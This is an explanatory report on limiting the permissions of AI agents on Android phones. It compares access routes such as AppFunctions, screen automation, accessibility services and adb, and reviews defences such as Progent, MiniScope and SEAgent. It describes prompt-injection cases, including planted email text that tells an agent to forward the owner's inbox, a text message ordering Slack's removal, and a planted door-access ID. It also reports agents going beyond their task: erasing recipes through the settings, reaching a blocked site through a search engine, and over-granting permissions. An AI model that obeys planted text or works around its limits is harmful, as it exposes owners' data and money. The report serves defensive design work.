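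These are Google's own statements about its product, without test results. Google also said that switches in the settings for turning on Gemini's automation for particular apps would come "later this year". In August, *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported a new section of the settings for keeping track of agents, which is related but is not a switch for each app. The new Pixel features for December listed in GoogleWatchBlog's *Android Update* (2026) do not include such switches, so their release remains unconfirmed.

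Per-app permissions would have kept Liu and colleagues' agent out of the phone's settings, where it erased every recipe, but they do less to prevent harm inside an allowed app. An agent with access to a delivery app can order any meal to any saved address. If the owner allows both her email and a shopping app, the agent can copy text from one into the other.

### How an agent taps

Android's source code contains a framework called Computer Control that closely matches what Google describes for Gemini, although aospbooks does not state that Gemini uses it. An agent must hold the ACCESS_COMPUTER_CONTROL permission. It then requests a session and lists the apps it would operate, and Android asks the owner to approve.

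If she does, Android creates a virtual display, a screen that exists only in the phone's memory. The agent opens the apps there while the owner uses the real screen. It can take screenshots, read the accessibility tree and send taps, swipes and text through a virtual touchscreen. Only the program that opened the session can send input to it. The owner can see a mirrored copy of the display and touch it herself, and the app launcher can mark which apps an agent is using.

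A session fits least privilege better than a standing permission because it names its apps and ends. Android also requires that each app on the list be one the owner could open from her home screen, and that none be the system component that manages permissions. The second rule keeps an agent from targeting that component to grant itself more access, but it does not specify what happens when an allowed app shows its own permission dialog. Neither rule excludes the phone's settings, so an owner who approved a session that included them would recreate the conditions of the recipe accident.

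Android gets much less information about an agent's actions when the agent taps the screen than when it calls functions. It receives an instruction to tap at certain pixel coordinates, and the same tap may open a menu on one screen and pay for an order on the next. An enforcement point would have to work out from the screen what the button does. The app's developer can change that screen at any time, and an attacker who controls some of its text can make one button look like another.

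Android has an older, broader permission for the same purpose, INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program send taps and keystrokes to any app on the phone, with no session and no list of apps. Android reserves it for software signed by the phone maker, and the owner has no ordinary setting for granting or removing it. ByteDance's use of this permission for the Doubao phone assistant soon led to a dispute with the makers of other apps. Only the assistant's own code or extra checks added by the phone maker can limit which apps such an assistant may operate.

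### Acting while the phone is locked

An agent that stops whenever the phone locks will leave many tasks half done. Android Authority's *Locked device?* (2026) reported in July that an Android system app contained unreleased text about a permission that would let a trusted app see and operate the apps the phone's owner has allowed "even if the screen is locked". The owner would confirm a PIN to pair the trusted app with the phone, and could later turn features on or off in the settings. The text lists screen automation separately from "proactive assistance", which would use what is on the screen to offer suggestions.

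No released version of Android is known to include this permission. *Android's most powerful app permission* (Vargas, 2026) describes the system as unfinished, and Android Authority cautions that features found in this way may never reach the public. The code for Computer Control that is already public includes an error message for refusing a session because the phone is locked, but also an option that keeps the virtual display unlocked. The option's name suggests that a session started before the phone locks could continue afterwards.

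A PIN entered at pairing proves that the owner agreed to the arrangement that day, but not that she approves of a task three weeks later, when the phone is in her bag and a stranger's message has just arrived. The live view and the takeover button are of little use then, because she is not looking. A cautious design would limit what an agent can do on a locked phone, for instance by letting it check a delivery time but not place an order. The text that Android Authority found mentions a choice of apps but no such limit on operations.

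### Accessibility services

Developers who cannot get a system permission have long been able to operate the screen through an accessibility service, a facility meant for disabled users' software, such as screen readers. Once the owner switches the service on in the settings, it can read what other apps display, observe what she does and perform gestures for her in those apps. She cannot confine it to one app or one task, so this is about as far from least privilege as an ordinary app can get.

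Automation tools, launchers and monitoring apps have used Android's accessibility access for purposes unrelated to disability. Google has begun to restrict it for phone owners who turn on Advanced Protection, an optional security mode introduced in Android 16. Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reported that the mode now blocks this access for any app that Android does not classify as an accessibility tool. Android also revokes it from such apps that already have it.

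The reporters tried this on a Pixel 9a with dynamicSpot, an app that shows floating pop-ups, and could not grant it the access. The same app still worked under Advanced Protection on a phone with Android 16. They expected the finished Android 17 to include the restriction, but they tested only the beta.

The restriction would block third-party agents that rely on accessibility access, but only for owners who have turned on Advanced Protection. It also depends on how an app is classified, not on what the app does, so a genuine screen reader keeps its full access, as would an agent built into one. Since December, Pixel owners have been able to pause Advanced Protection for three hours, after which it turns back on automatically, according to GoogleWatchBlog. The pause is sensible for people who briefly need a blocked feature, but a fraudster on the phone might talk an owner into using it.

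### Command-line access

Some agents work mainly by running shell commands, so they can do anything the shell can do. What the shell can do depends on where it runs. In a terminal app on the phone, commands run inside that app's sandbox, with that app's permissions. An agent on a computer connected to the phone usually works through the Android Debug Bridge (adb), a tool meant for developers. To allow this, the owner turns on debugging in the phone's settings and approves the computer once.

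After that approval, Android treats the commands as coming from a user called "shell". Android gave this user its permissions in advance, so the permission dialogs an app would trigger do not appear. The shell user can take screenshots, send taps, copy photos and downloads from the phone's shared storage, and grant permissions to apps. It normally cannot read apps' private files. On a rooted phone, which its owner has altered to give programs full administrative control, the agent can read those files too, and the separation between apps no longer protects anything from it.

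According to aospbooks, the shell is the only built-in entry on Android's list of agents approved to use AppFunctions. Google supplies shell commands that let developers list and run an app's functions for testing. Someone with command-line access can also add agents to the testing part of the list and record grants for them. This is reasonable on a developer's test phone, but on a phone in everyday use it lets an agent with command-line access change the rules meant to contain it.

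Android can log that a command came from the shell, but it cannot reliably tell whether the owner or an agent typed it. Any finer limit has to come from the agent's runtime, and few of the open-source agents that Pirch and colleagues examined have such a limit. Approving commands by name is not enough, because a command that reads one file can usually read another.

The owner can end this access by unplugging the phone, switching off debugging and withdrawing her approval of the computer. Changes the agent has already made stay in place, including any permission it granted to another app. She would have to find and undo these changes one at a time.

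### The routes side by side

A limit on one route does not automatically apply to the others. Android checks function calls separately from approving screen sessions, and accessibility services have their own switch. If an owner blocks an assistant from calling her notes app's functions, the assistant could still open the app and read the notes if it has screen access. Complete mediation would require one rule for the notes app that applied to every route. The table shows the status of each route in December 2026.

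| Route | Who grants access | Narrowest built-in limit | What the system can see | How to withdraw it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppFunctions | Google or the phone maker approves the agent; the owner can restrict it by app | One agent in one app; developers can disable single functions | App, function and details of the call | Block the agent for that app in settings | Shipped from Android 16; Gemini's link to outside apps in preview; user-control property added in 37.2 |
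| Apple's App Intents | The app's developer declares the action | One action, with optional authentication and confirmation | Action and its details | Depends on the system feature that runs the action | Shipped since iOS 16 |
| Gemini's screen automation | Google chooses the supported apps; the owner allows them | One app | App in use, and taps on its screen | Stop the task or take over | Beta since February 2026; release of per-app switches unconfirmed |
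| Computer Control | The system grants the permission; the owner approves each session | Named apps for one session | Apps in the session, and the position of each tap | Close the session | In Android's public source code |
| INJECT_EVENTS | The phone maker | None; covers every app | Taps and keystrokes | No ordinary setting | Shipped, for system software only |
| Screen access while locked | The owner, by PIN | Chosen apps | Not known | Switch in settings | Seen only in unreleased code |
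| Accessibility service | The owner, in settings | None; covers every app | Which service is on, and its gestures | Switch it off, or turn on Advanced Protection if the app is not an accessibility tool | Shipped; the Advanced Protection block confirmed in Android 17 Beta 2 |
| Command line through adb | The owner approves a computer | None below the shell's own permissions | Commands from "shell", whoever sent them | Switch off debugging and withdraw approval | Shipped, as a developer tool |

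## Limiting permissions to the task in hand

Today, a phone's owner can generally limit which apps an agent uses, but not what it can do within them. An agent that opens her email to find one verification code can also read years of other messages, and send or delete mail. Permissions tied to the agent itself are broader still, because they must cover everything she might ask it to do.

Several research groups have tried tying permissions to the task instead. Their systems work out from the owner's request what the agent needs, grant only that, and withdraw it afterwards. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, estimated that limiting an office agent to its department's permissions cut its risk-weighted exposure by 27.9 per cent, compared with granting it every permission. Adding limits based on the text of each task raised the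 reduction to 84.4 per cent. The requests came from an invented company, and the measure also counts permissions that the system wrongly withheld as reduced exposure, so the real benefit is smaller than the second figure suggests.

### From a request to a temporary policy

*Who Grants the Agent Power?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSentry, a program that checks everything a phone agent tries to do. Suppose the phone's owner asks the agent to register her for App X, using a code that will arrive by email. AgentSentry first turns her request into a structured record called the task context. It then builds a temporary policy from security templates that match this kind of task.

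In AgentSentry, an enforcement point intercepts each action the agent attempts, and a separate component checks whether a rule in the policy allows it. If no rule does, AgentSentry blocks the action. This default-deny approach applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. When the task ends, AgentSentry withdraws the whole policy.

Each rule has the form

(Agent, Resource, Operation, Context) → {Allow, Deny}

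The resource can be as narrow as email from one sender. The operation is something like reading or writing, and the context ties the rule to one task and a lifetime. For the registration, the policy works like this:

| Agent | Resource | Operation | Context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's agent | Email from App X's domain | Read | Registering for App X, for a short time | Allowed by a rule |
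| The owner's agent | Any email | Send or forward | Registering for App X | Blocked, because no rule allows it |

In the researchers' demonstration, the verification email contained the code and an instruction to send all the owner's emails to the attacker. Without AgentSentry, the agent forwarded her mail. With it, the agent read the code and completed the registration, but AgentSentry blocked its attempt to send email. The attack failed because the task did not require sending email. Restricting the agent to email from App X did not keep out the planted text, because the agent had to read the message that contained it.

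The only evidence for AgentSentry is this demonstration on an emulator. It shows that the design can work, but not how often it would stop an attack or block something the owner wanted. Cai and colleagues also do not say who would write the templates or what happens when a request fits none of them.

The lifetime in each rule matters because an agent's loop normally runs until the model ends the task, so a compromised agent could keep a task open to retain its permissions. If permission to read the code expires after a few minutes, the agent cannot extend it by keeping the task open.

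Aura, another design for phones, gives each app its own sandboxed agent and leaves decisions about permissions to a central "agent kernel", according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026).

### Finding the smallest set of permissions

Templates are only useful for tasks that somebody has foreseen. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates the permissions each task needs. It is for agents that use online accounts such as Gmail and Slack. These services already group their operations into permissions under OAuth, a standard that lets an outside program use an account without learning its password.

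MiniScope arranges each service's permissions in a hierarchy. If one permission covers all of another's operations and more, MiniScope places it higher and treats it as more sensitive. It relies on the published lists of operations because permission names can mislead. In Google Calendar, for example, permission to read "public events" covers more operations than permission to read "events", although its name sounds narrower.

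When the owner makes a request, the agent submits a plan of the operations it intends to call. MiniScope then looks for the set of permissions with the lowest total cost, counting a permission's cost as the number of operations it allows. If *x*<sub>*v*</sub> is 1 when MiniScope selects permission *v* and 0 when it does not, the problem is to

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*<sub>*v*</sub>

while making sure that the selected permissions cover every operation in the plan.

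Picking the narrowest permission for each operation separately, though simpler, can grant too much. For example, a task might need to list the owner's calendars and read one event. One permission covers listing calendars and two other operations, a second covers reading events and three others, and a third covers both needed operations and three others. Choosing separately gives the agent the first two permissions, which allow seven operations in total, while the third alone allows five. Such overlaps are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have more than one possible route through the hierarchy.

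MiniScope gives the agent no access at first. When a plan needs a new permission, the owner chooses whether to allow it always, for this session, once, or not at all, much as she would for a phone app. MiniScope then checks every call against the permissions she has granted, and it withholds her real credentials from the agent so that the agent cannot bypass the check. Session permissions last until the conversation ends, which may be several tasks later, and choosing "always allow" creates a standing permission.

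Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model wrote for ten real applications, including Gmail, Dropbox, Notion, Zoom and Slack, which alone has 247 operations. Some requests needed one operation and others combined several applications. MiniScope added 1 to 6 per cent to the running time, not counting the time an owner would spend answering questions.

In the comparison system, a language model chose the permissions. The commercial models found the smallest set for 70 to 83 per cent of requests and the open models for 20 to 34 per cent. The researchers used MiniScope's own answer as the correct one, so no model could score higher than MiniScope. The results still show that models often grant more than a plan needs. In the worst case, one model's choices for requests across several applications allowed on average 2.19 times as many operations as MiniScope's. Such requests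 took about 20 seconds when GPT-5 chose the permissions, compared with 5 for MiniScope.

The researchers also used MiniScope to check the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to people's accounts, and found six that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector was advertised as read-only, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete email.

### Rules about the details of a call

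Permission to send messages on Slack typically lets an agent write to anyone in the workspace. Progent, a system by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), can set narrower limits because its rules cover the details of a call as well as the tool. For example, a rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice. Such a rule comes close to the capabilities that Hardy preferred.

Progent applies rules that forbid a call before those that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule covers. By default it tells the agent why it blocked a call, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task. A language model writes these rules, but ordinary code enforces them.

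Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated email, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted instructions. Attacks succeeded 39.9 per cent of the time without Progent and 1.0 per cent with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. The researchers report that the agents completed about as many of the owner's tasks as before. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The researchers' handwritten rules stopped those attacks too.

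### Rules about where information came from

A policy can also restrict an action according to the information that led to it. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) take this approach with SEAgent in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. They call SEAgent a mandatory access control framework, which means that the same central rules apply to every task.

SEAgent relies on labels that record what each tool acts on, whether it reads or changes things, how sensitive the operation is, and whether its results are private or come from an untrusted source. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph of how information moves between tools. One rule blocks any path from untrusted outside content to a tool that makes a change of moderate or high sensitivity. In one example, an incoming text message contains an instruction to uninstall Slack. The graph connects the message to the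 uninstall tool, so SEAgent blocks the operation.

The table compares agents with and without each framework. "Correct tool calls" is the share of calls that matched the expected answer, including their details.

| Framework | Benchmark | Measure | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Progent | ASB | Successful attacks | 70.3% | 3.9% |
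| SEAgent | AgentDojo | Successful attacks | 39.1% | 0% |
| SEAgent | API-Bank, one tool | Correct tool calls | 70.3% | 74.7% |
| SEAgent | API-Bank, two tools | Correct tool calls | 79.3% | 71.3% |
| SEAgent | API-Bank, three or more tools | Correct tool calls | 63.4% | 67.9% |

SEAgent's perfect score against attacks and its scores for ordinary work come from different benchmarks. This matters because its rule also hinders an owner who wants the agent to act on outside text, for instance by paying a bill that arrived by email. On API-Bank, SEAgent blocked only two legitimate tasks, both because the agent had looked something up on Wikipedia before trying to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit it, so attackers could exploit this.

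SEAgent also allows any action that no rule covers, the opposite of default deny. It won't block attacks that its rules miss or attacks that use a wrongly labelled tool.

Withdrawing permissions at the end of a task leaves any planted text in the agent's context, where it may affect the next task. SEAgent clears the context after each request. It keeps a separate history that records whether each entry came from the owner or a tool, and brings back the entries that seem relevant to the owner's next request. This could solve the GitLab problem that Christodorescu and colleagues described, in which wiping the context is safe but loses what the agent has learned. However, the memory may make tool calls less accurate. In a test with it switched on, correct tool calls fell from 73.0 to 68.3 per cent overall, and from 74.4 to 50.0 per cent on tasks with two tools.

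### Who writes the policy

App developers know what each operation does but not what a particular owner wants done today. The owner knows, but few owners could write a permission rule for it. A language model can write one in seconds, though the rule may be wrong. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticises Progent because Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

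One compromise is for developers to write the possible policies and for a model to choose among them. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents that use a web browser. A shop's developers might write a policy that allows purchases below a certain price, and the model would select it and fill in the price from the owner's request. The best models selected and filled in the right policies more than 94 per cent of the time. The remaining errors are limited to policies that a developer has thought about.

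Noyan's tests show a trade-off between granting unnecessary permissions and withholding necessary ones. The models had to select which of 15 permissions each of 100 office tasks needed. A small model trained for the job granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23 per cent of tasks and withheld a necessary one in 21 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, granted too much in 42 per cent and too little in 11 per cent. An attacker can exploit an unnecessary permission, while a missing one makes the task fail or requires the owner to answer another question.

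Before the tests, Noyan decided that a model would be good enough for office use if fewer than 10 per cent of tasks lacked a permission they needed and, on average, at least 90 per cent of the grants of each permission were correct. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. Noyan could reduce the unnecessary grants by using a fixed list of approved cases for external email, but the missing permissions were spread too evenly for a similar fix.

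The agent doing the task is a poor choice to write its own permission policy because it is the most exposed to planted text. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) found that even without such text, agents answering permission dialogs did not consistently apply least privilege.

### Requests that mislead the policy writer

The safest time to write a policy is before the agent has read any outside content. Progent's model writes its first policy at that point, from the owner's request and the list of available tools. With no later changes, this policy reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5 per cent.

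Shi and colleagues assume that the request itself is harmless. Zhu and colleagues trust the owner's instructions but not everything in her message, because she may have pasted in text from a web page. If the policy writer treats that text as part of her request, an attacker can influence the policy as well as the agent. Noyan warns that a model will grant whatever permissions a poisoned task description calls for.

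A phone could mark which words the owner typed and show only those to the policy writer. That would work for "summarise this article", but not for "do what this letter asks", where the pasted text determines which permissions the agent needs.

Fixed prohibitions offer some protection when the policy writer has been misled. Noyan tested rules that ban certain combinations of permissions whatever the task. With the model bypassed, these rules removed only 11.5 to 13.6 per cent of the risk-weighted permissions available to three departments. They also blocked 6 to 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. Noyan concludes that such rules need finer-grained permissions and should apply while the agent is working, when the order of its actions is known.

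An honest request may also be too vague to limit permissions much. "Sort out my inbox" could mean adding labels or deleting thousands of messages. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that an ambiguous request can lead Progent to grant more than the task needs. The policy writer could ask the owner what she means, or start with the permissions needed for the less harmful reading and let her add more.

### What a tap means

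AgentSentry's policy for registering with App X depends on recognising an attempt to send email. This is easy if the agent calls a function named "send email", but Cai and colleagues do not explain how their prototype recognises a tap that sends an email. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot yet handle agents that operate a graphical interface, but suggest that a future version might confine clicks to one region of the screen.

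Browser agents have the same problem with clicks, and Meng and colleagues found that blocking a particular step did not solve it. In their early experiments, an agent that could not go directly to the website Hacker News found it through a search engine and clicked the result.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the difficulty to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the operating system controls which files a browser may change, and the browser controls which cookies each website receives. Each makes the decisions it has the information for. An agent turns a general request directly into taps or commands, with no layer in between where a rule about "deleting email" would have a clear meaning.

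ceLLMate avoids clicks by checking the requests that the browser sends to a website's server. Whichever button the agent presses, adding a login key to an account on GitLab produces the same kind of request. Developers publish a list that matches requests to actions, and ceLLMate blocks the actions that the task's policy does not allow. It stopped the attacks in a benchmark called WASP and added between 7.25 and 15 per cent to the running time.

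This would be harder on a phone. Apps normally encrypt their traffic before sending it, so Android would need a way to inspect it, and every app's developer would have to publish a list. Some harmful actions also involve no server. For example, Liu and colleagues saw an agent erase a collection of recipes stored on the phone.

A checker could instead read the screen to find out what a button does, but an attacker may have faked what it shows. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (2026) points out that Android gives third-party agents no trusted indicator to distinguish a real system dialog from one an attacker has drawn. *OS-Sentinel* (2025) describes a test environment that records changes inside the phone along with screenshots. The records of internal changes are better evidence of what a tap did, but they show a change only after it has happened, which may be too late for a payment.

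Rules as detailed as Progent's would therefore suit AppFunctions much better than screen automation. The most dependable limit on an agent that taps the screen is still the list of apps it can open.

### Harm within the permitted scope

An attacker may be able to exploit the actions that even a well-chosen policy allows. Ji and colleagues demonstrated this against CaMeL, an earlier defence that uses the owner's request to fix the order of the agent's tool calls, so that outside text cannot add a step. In their example, a smart-home owner asked the agent to give her daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. The attacker had added text to the message giving a different ID. The agent followed its approved plan and gave the attacker access.

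A phone agent could make the same mistake if its owner asked it to pay a plumber using the account number in the plumber's last message. A policy could limit the payment to one payee and a sensible amount. But if the policy takes the account number from the message, an attacker who can alter the message can choose who gets the money. The policy needs another source for the number, such as an earlier payment to the same plumber. SEAgent's rule would stop the fraud by blocking payments that depend on untrusted messages, but it would also block the genuine payment.

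An attacker may also influence a choice that the owner has left to the agent. If she asks for a hotel in Paris, planted text can steer the agent towards a particular hotel, and booking it is within the task. Shi and colleagues left two attacks of this kind out of their AgentDojo tests. They argue that someone who controls the hotel's listing could falsify it instead, which would fool a person as well. This is a reasonable limit on what a permission system should have to prevent, but the 1.0 per cent figure therefore excludes some ways the owner could lose money.

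Private information can also leak through a permitted action. To register for App X, the agent has to type into App X's form, and a planted instruction could make it enter private details there without sending any email. AgentSentry's limit on reading reduces this risk, because an agent that can open only App X's messages has much less to leak. The limit would not protect anything already in the agent's context from earlier tasks.

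### When a task grows

Some tasks need permissions that nobody could predict from the request. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the owner asks her agent to do the tasks in an email headed "TODOs for the week". Progent's first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of her recent emails to her Slack account, so the agent needs permission to read more email and use Slack. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward her inbox to a stranger. The real task and the attack both arrive as text in an email and require new permissions.

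Progent deals with this by treating additions and restrictions differently. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

that is, if it allows nothing that the old policy did not. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, checks each proposed change. Narrowings take effect at once. When the agent learns the owner's Slack name, for instance, Progent limits its messages to that name. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval, either from the owner or under rules set in advance. Planted text may persuade the model to propose permission to forward the inbox, but Progent will not add it silently.

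In the AgentDojo tests, only 6 per cent of policy changes were expansions. The effect of the approval step depends on who answers:

| How Progent handled changes | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Kept the first policy throughout | 2.5% |
| Approved every expansion automatically | 1.0% |
| Refused every expansion | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Had a person review the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

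Progent's main result comes from tests in which it automatically approved every expansion, so the approval step stopped nothing. The low attack success rate therefore depended on the model writing sensible policies and mostly not being misled by planted text. When the researchers targeted the policy writer, the attacks succeeded only slightly more often. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* still warns that planted text could cause an update to loosen the limits, which automatic approval would not prevent. The result with human review is also a best case, because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness.

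MiniScope prompts the owner again whenever a revised plan needs more access. In one of its examples, she asks the agent to reply to an email about a film night. The email contains an instruction to delete it after replying, so the new plan requires permission to send and delete messages. She can see that deletion was not part of her request, and refuse. But MiniScope requests both permissions together, so if she refuses, the task ends without a reply.

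Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that MiniScope would prompt for confirmation on 18 to 60 per cent of requests, depending on how the simulated owner tended to answer. AgentSentry would prompt less often, because Cai and colleagues describe no way to widen a policy during a task. If the restaurant in the earlier example required a deposit before moving the booking, an agent under AgentSentry would have to stop, and the owner would have to make a new request that included the payment.

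## Which actions should need a confirmation

A policy for moving a dinner booking may allow the agent to pay a deposit, but the phone's owner may still want to see the amount before the money leaves her account. She saves little effort if the agent asks about every step, but without any confirmations she would discover its mistakes only after it had acted.

The agent should generally ask before it contacts other people, spends money, destroys data or installs software. Only the owner should change the phone's security settings or the agent's own limits. Most other actions can go ahead without confirmation, although some need a way to undo them. Google and OpenAI have published partial lists that agree with much of this division. The full set of tiers is a reasoned proposal that nobody has tested on phone owners.

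### Six questions about an action

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that carried out tasks in a web browser. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company graded the agent's actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. For a phone, it helps to divide these criteria into six questions:

- Can the owner undo the action?
- Does it reach other people?
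- Does it cost money or commit her to something?
- Does it expose private data?
- Does it change the phone's own security?
- Did she ask for exactly this?

The owner can undo an action only if she notices it in time. OpenAI ran Operator without safeguards on 100 everyday tasks, such as shopping and managing email, and found 13 errors. Eight were easy to reverse within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or possibly severe: an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a wrong food order, and a medication reminder with the wrong date. The owner can correct a reminder in seconds, but she may not notice the error until she has missed a dose.

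An action that involves other people is harder to reverse, because the phone's owner cannot make them forget a message or a call. They may also rely on what the agent said in her name.

An action can commit the owner to a contract even if the price looks acceptable. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent may be allowed to pay the supplier the renewal fee, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. On a phone, a free trial that turns into a monthly charge would raise the same problem.

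A web page can transmit each character as the agent types it, so private data can leave the phone before the agent presses "submit". OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* therefore treats typing sensitive information into a form as sending it, and advises asking before the agent types.

Changes to the phone's security call for particular caution because they outlast the task and weaken the protection of everything else on the phone. If the agent turns off the screen lock to finish a task, anyone who picks up the phone afterwards can open it.

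Only the owner's own words should count as approval for an action. If she says "restart my phone", the agent has her approval to restart it. It doesn't have her approval if it decides on its own to restart the phone to fix a frozen app, which could cut off a call. OpenAI tells developers that emails, pasted text and instructions on the screen never give permission by themselves.

The strictest answer should determine the tier. If a designer averaged the answers instead, an agent could switch off the screen lock without asking for confirmation, because that action is free, private and invisible to other people.

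### Four tiers for phone actions

The agent can act freely when a mistake would do almost no harm. When a mistake would matter but be easy to reverse, the agent can act at once, tell the owner and offer to undo the action. For more serious actions, it should prepare everything and ask just before the final step. It should leave a few changes entirely to the owner.

| Action | Tier | Main reason | What would change the tier |
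|---|---|---|---|
| Set a timer | Act freely | Harmless and easy to notice | – |
| Play or pause music | Act freely | Harmless and easy to notice | A speaker in someone else's room: confirm |
| Turn on the flashlight | Act freely | Harmless and easy to notice | – |
| Check the battery or the weather | Act freely | Changes nothing | – |
| Read a conversation the owner named | Act freely | Changes nothing | The conversation holds bank codes or medical details: confirm |
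| Add a calendar entry | Act and offer undo | Easy to remove | Inviting other people: confirm |
| Edit a note | Act and offer undo | The app can restore the old text | No earlier version: confirm |
| Archive an email | Act and offer undo | The email stays in the account | Hundreds at once: confirm |
| Delete an alarm | Act and offer undo | Easy to set again | All alarms at once: confirm |
| Put an item in a shopping basket | Act and offer undo | No money has moved | A button that buys immediately: confirm |
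| Move a photo to the bin | Act and offer undo | Recoverable for a while | Emptying the bin: confirm |
| Send a message | Confirm first | Reaches another person | The owner dictated the text and named the recipient: act |
| Make a call | Confirm first | Reaches another person | The owner named the person: act |
| Place an order or send money | Confirm first | Costs money | A new payee: the owner enters the account number |
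| Change a delivery address | Confirm first | Redirects later orders | An address she has used before: act and offer undo |
| Share her location | Confirm first | Exposes private data | No end date: owner only |
| Delete a file permanently | Confirm first | No way back | A temporary file the agent made: act freely |
| Install an app | Confirm first | Puts new code on the phone | From outside the phone's app store: owner only |
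| Change the screen lock or a password | Owner only | Protects everything else | – |
| Grant an app a permission | Owner only | Outlasts the task | For this task only: confirm |
| Widen the agent's own limits | Owner only | Could cancel the other tiers | An addition that ends with the task: confirm |
| Edit or delete the agent's log | Owner only | Could hide a bad action | – |

Only the owner should change the agent's limits. Asking for confirmation would be too weak a safeguard, because a single careless "yes" could remove every later confirmation. Temporary additions, like those Progent proposes during a task, are less dangerous because they expire.

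The owner-only tier need not be very inconvenient. Gemini can already open a named page of the phone's settings, according to Google's *Control your Android mobile device & apps with Utilities*, so the agent can find the right switch and leave the owner to press it. Requiring a tap would be a barrier for owners who use an agent because they have difficulty touching the screen. The rule should instead require the owner's approval through a route the agent cannot operate, which could be her voice or a hardware switch.

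### How the details change the tier

A message to Anna may need no question at all, or it may be the most dangerous thing the agent does that day. The difference lies in who chose the recipient and the words:

| Recipient | Text | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, named by the owner | Dictated by the owner | Send it |
| Anna, named by the owner | Written by the agent | Show the text and ask |
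| One of two contacts called Anna | Any | Ask which one |
| A number the owner has never used | Any | Ask, and point out that the number is new |
| A number from an email the agent has just read | Any | Ask, and show where the number came from |
| Anyone | Includes a bank security code | Leave it to the owner |

In the first row, the owner's request already contains everything a confirmation would show her. An enforcement point can compare the recipient and text of the function call with her words and allow the call if they match exactly. This check would work even if the agent were compromised, because the attacker could send only the message she had dictated. A misheard voice command is still a risk, so a phone might show the message for a few seconds before sending it.

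OpenAI is stricter and advises that an agent ask every time before sending anything on someone's behalf. In an example from the system card, a user tells Operator to email a request for a password reset, and Operator drafts the email, then asks whether to send it. Asking makes sense here because Operator wrote the text.

Whether an action needs confirmation should also depend on how many items it affects. Removing one email label is trivial, but OpenAI counted two bulk removals among Operator's more serious errors. For payments, the payee can matter more than the amount. A payment of $8 to the café the owner visits every week is less suspicious than one to an unknown account.

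An action may also need a different tier when the owner is away. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* gives the example of a scheduled task that archives unimportant emails every morning at seven. Archiving suits the undo tier, provided the owner can still undo it when she next looks at her inbox. Google advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks because an owner who is offline may be unable to stop a mistake. If a scheduled task reaches an action that needs confirmation, the agent should wait for her answer and not treat silence as agreement.

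The best time to ask for confirmation is just before the risky step. OpenAI advises developers to let the agent do as much safe work as it can first. The agent can then show the actual price, recipient and delivery address, which it may not know at the start. It can ask about several actions at once if they are imminent and clearly defined, but it should not seek approval for vague future steps.

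The screen may change while the owner is deciding. Sample code in a later version of OpenAI's guide rechecks a button's position just before clicking, in case the page has moved since the approval. A phone should similarly tie approval to the amount and the payee. If a taxi fare rises from $18 to $31 after the owner approves it, the agent should ask again.

### When a question is worth the interruption

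A simple rule can help a designer set thresholds within the tiers. The agent should ask when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the owner does not want the action, and *d* is the chance that she catches the problem if the agent asks. *L* is the loss she could not undo, and *c* is the loss from interrupting her. The left side is the average loss asking prevents.

Suppose that *p* is 0.005, so one action in 200 is unwanted, and that the owner catches 70 per cent of unwanted actions. Suppose also that each question takes her about five seconds, which costs $0.05 if she values her time at $36 an hour. For a $200 purchase that she cannot return, asking saves an average of 0.005 × 0.7 × $200 = $0.70. That is 14 times the cost of the question, so the agent should ask. For a $1 purchase, asking saves only $0.0035, so the agent should not ask. The break-even price is about $14.

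These values are illustrative, and the threshold is sensitive to them. Five of Operator's errors in 100 tasks were more serious, which suggests a *p* of 0.05 per task and would lower the threshold to $1.43. But that test used an early model without safeguards, and with only 100 tasks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. A task also includes many actions, most of them harmless. A designer would have to measure *p* for the particular product and kind of action.

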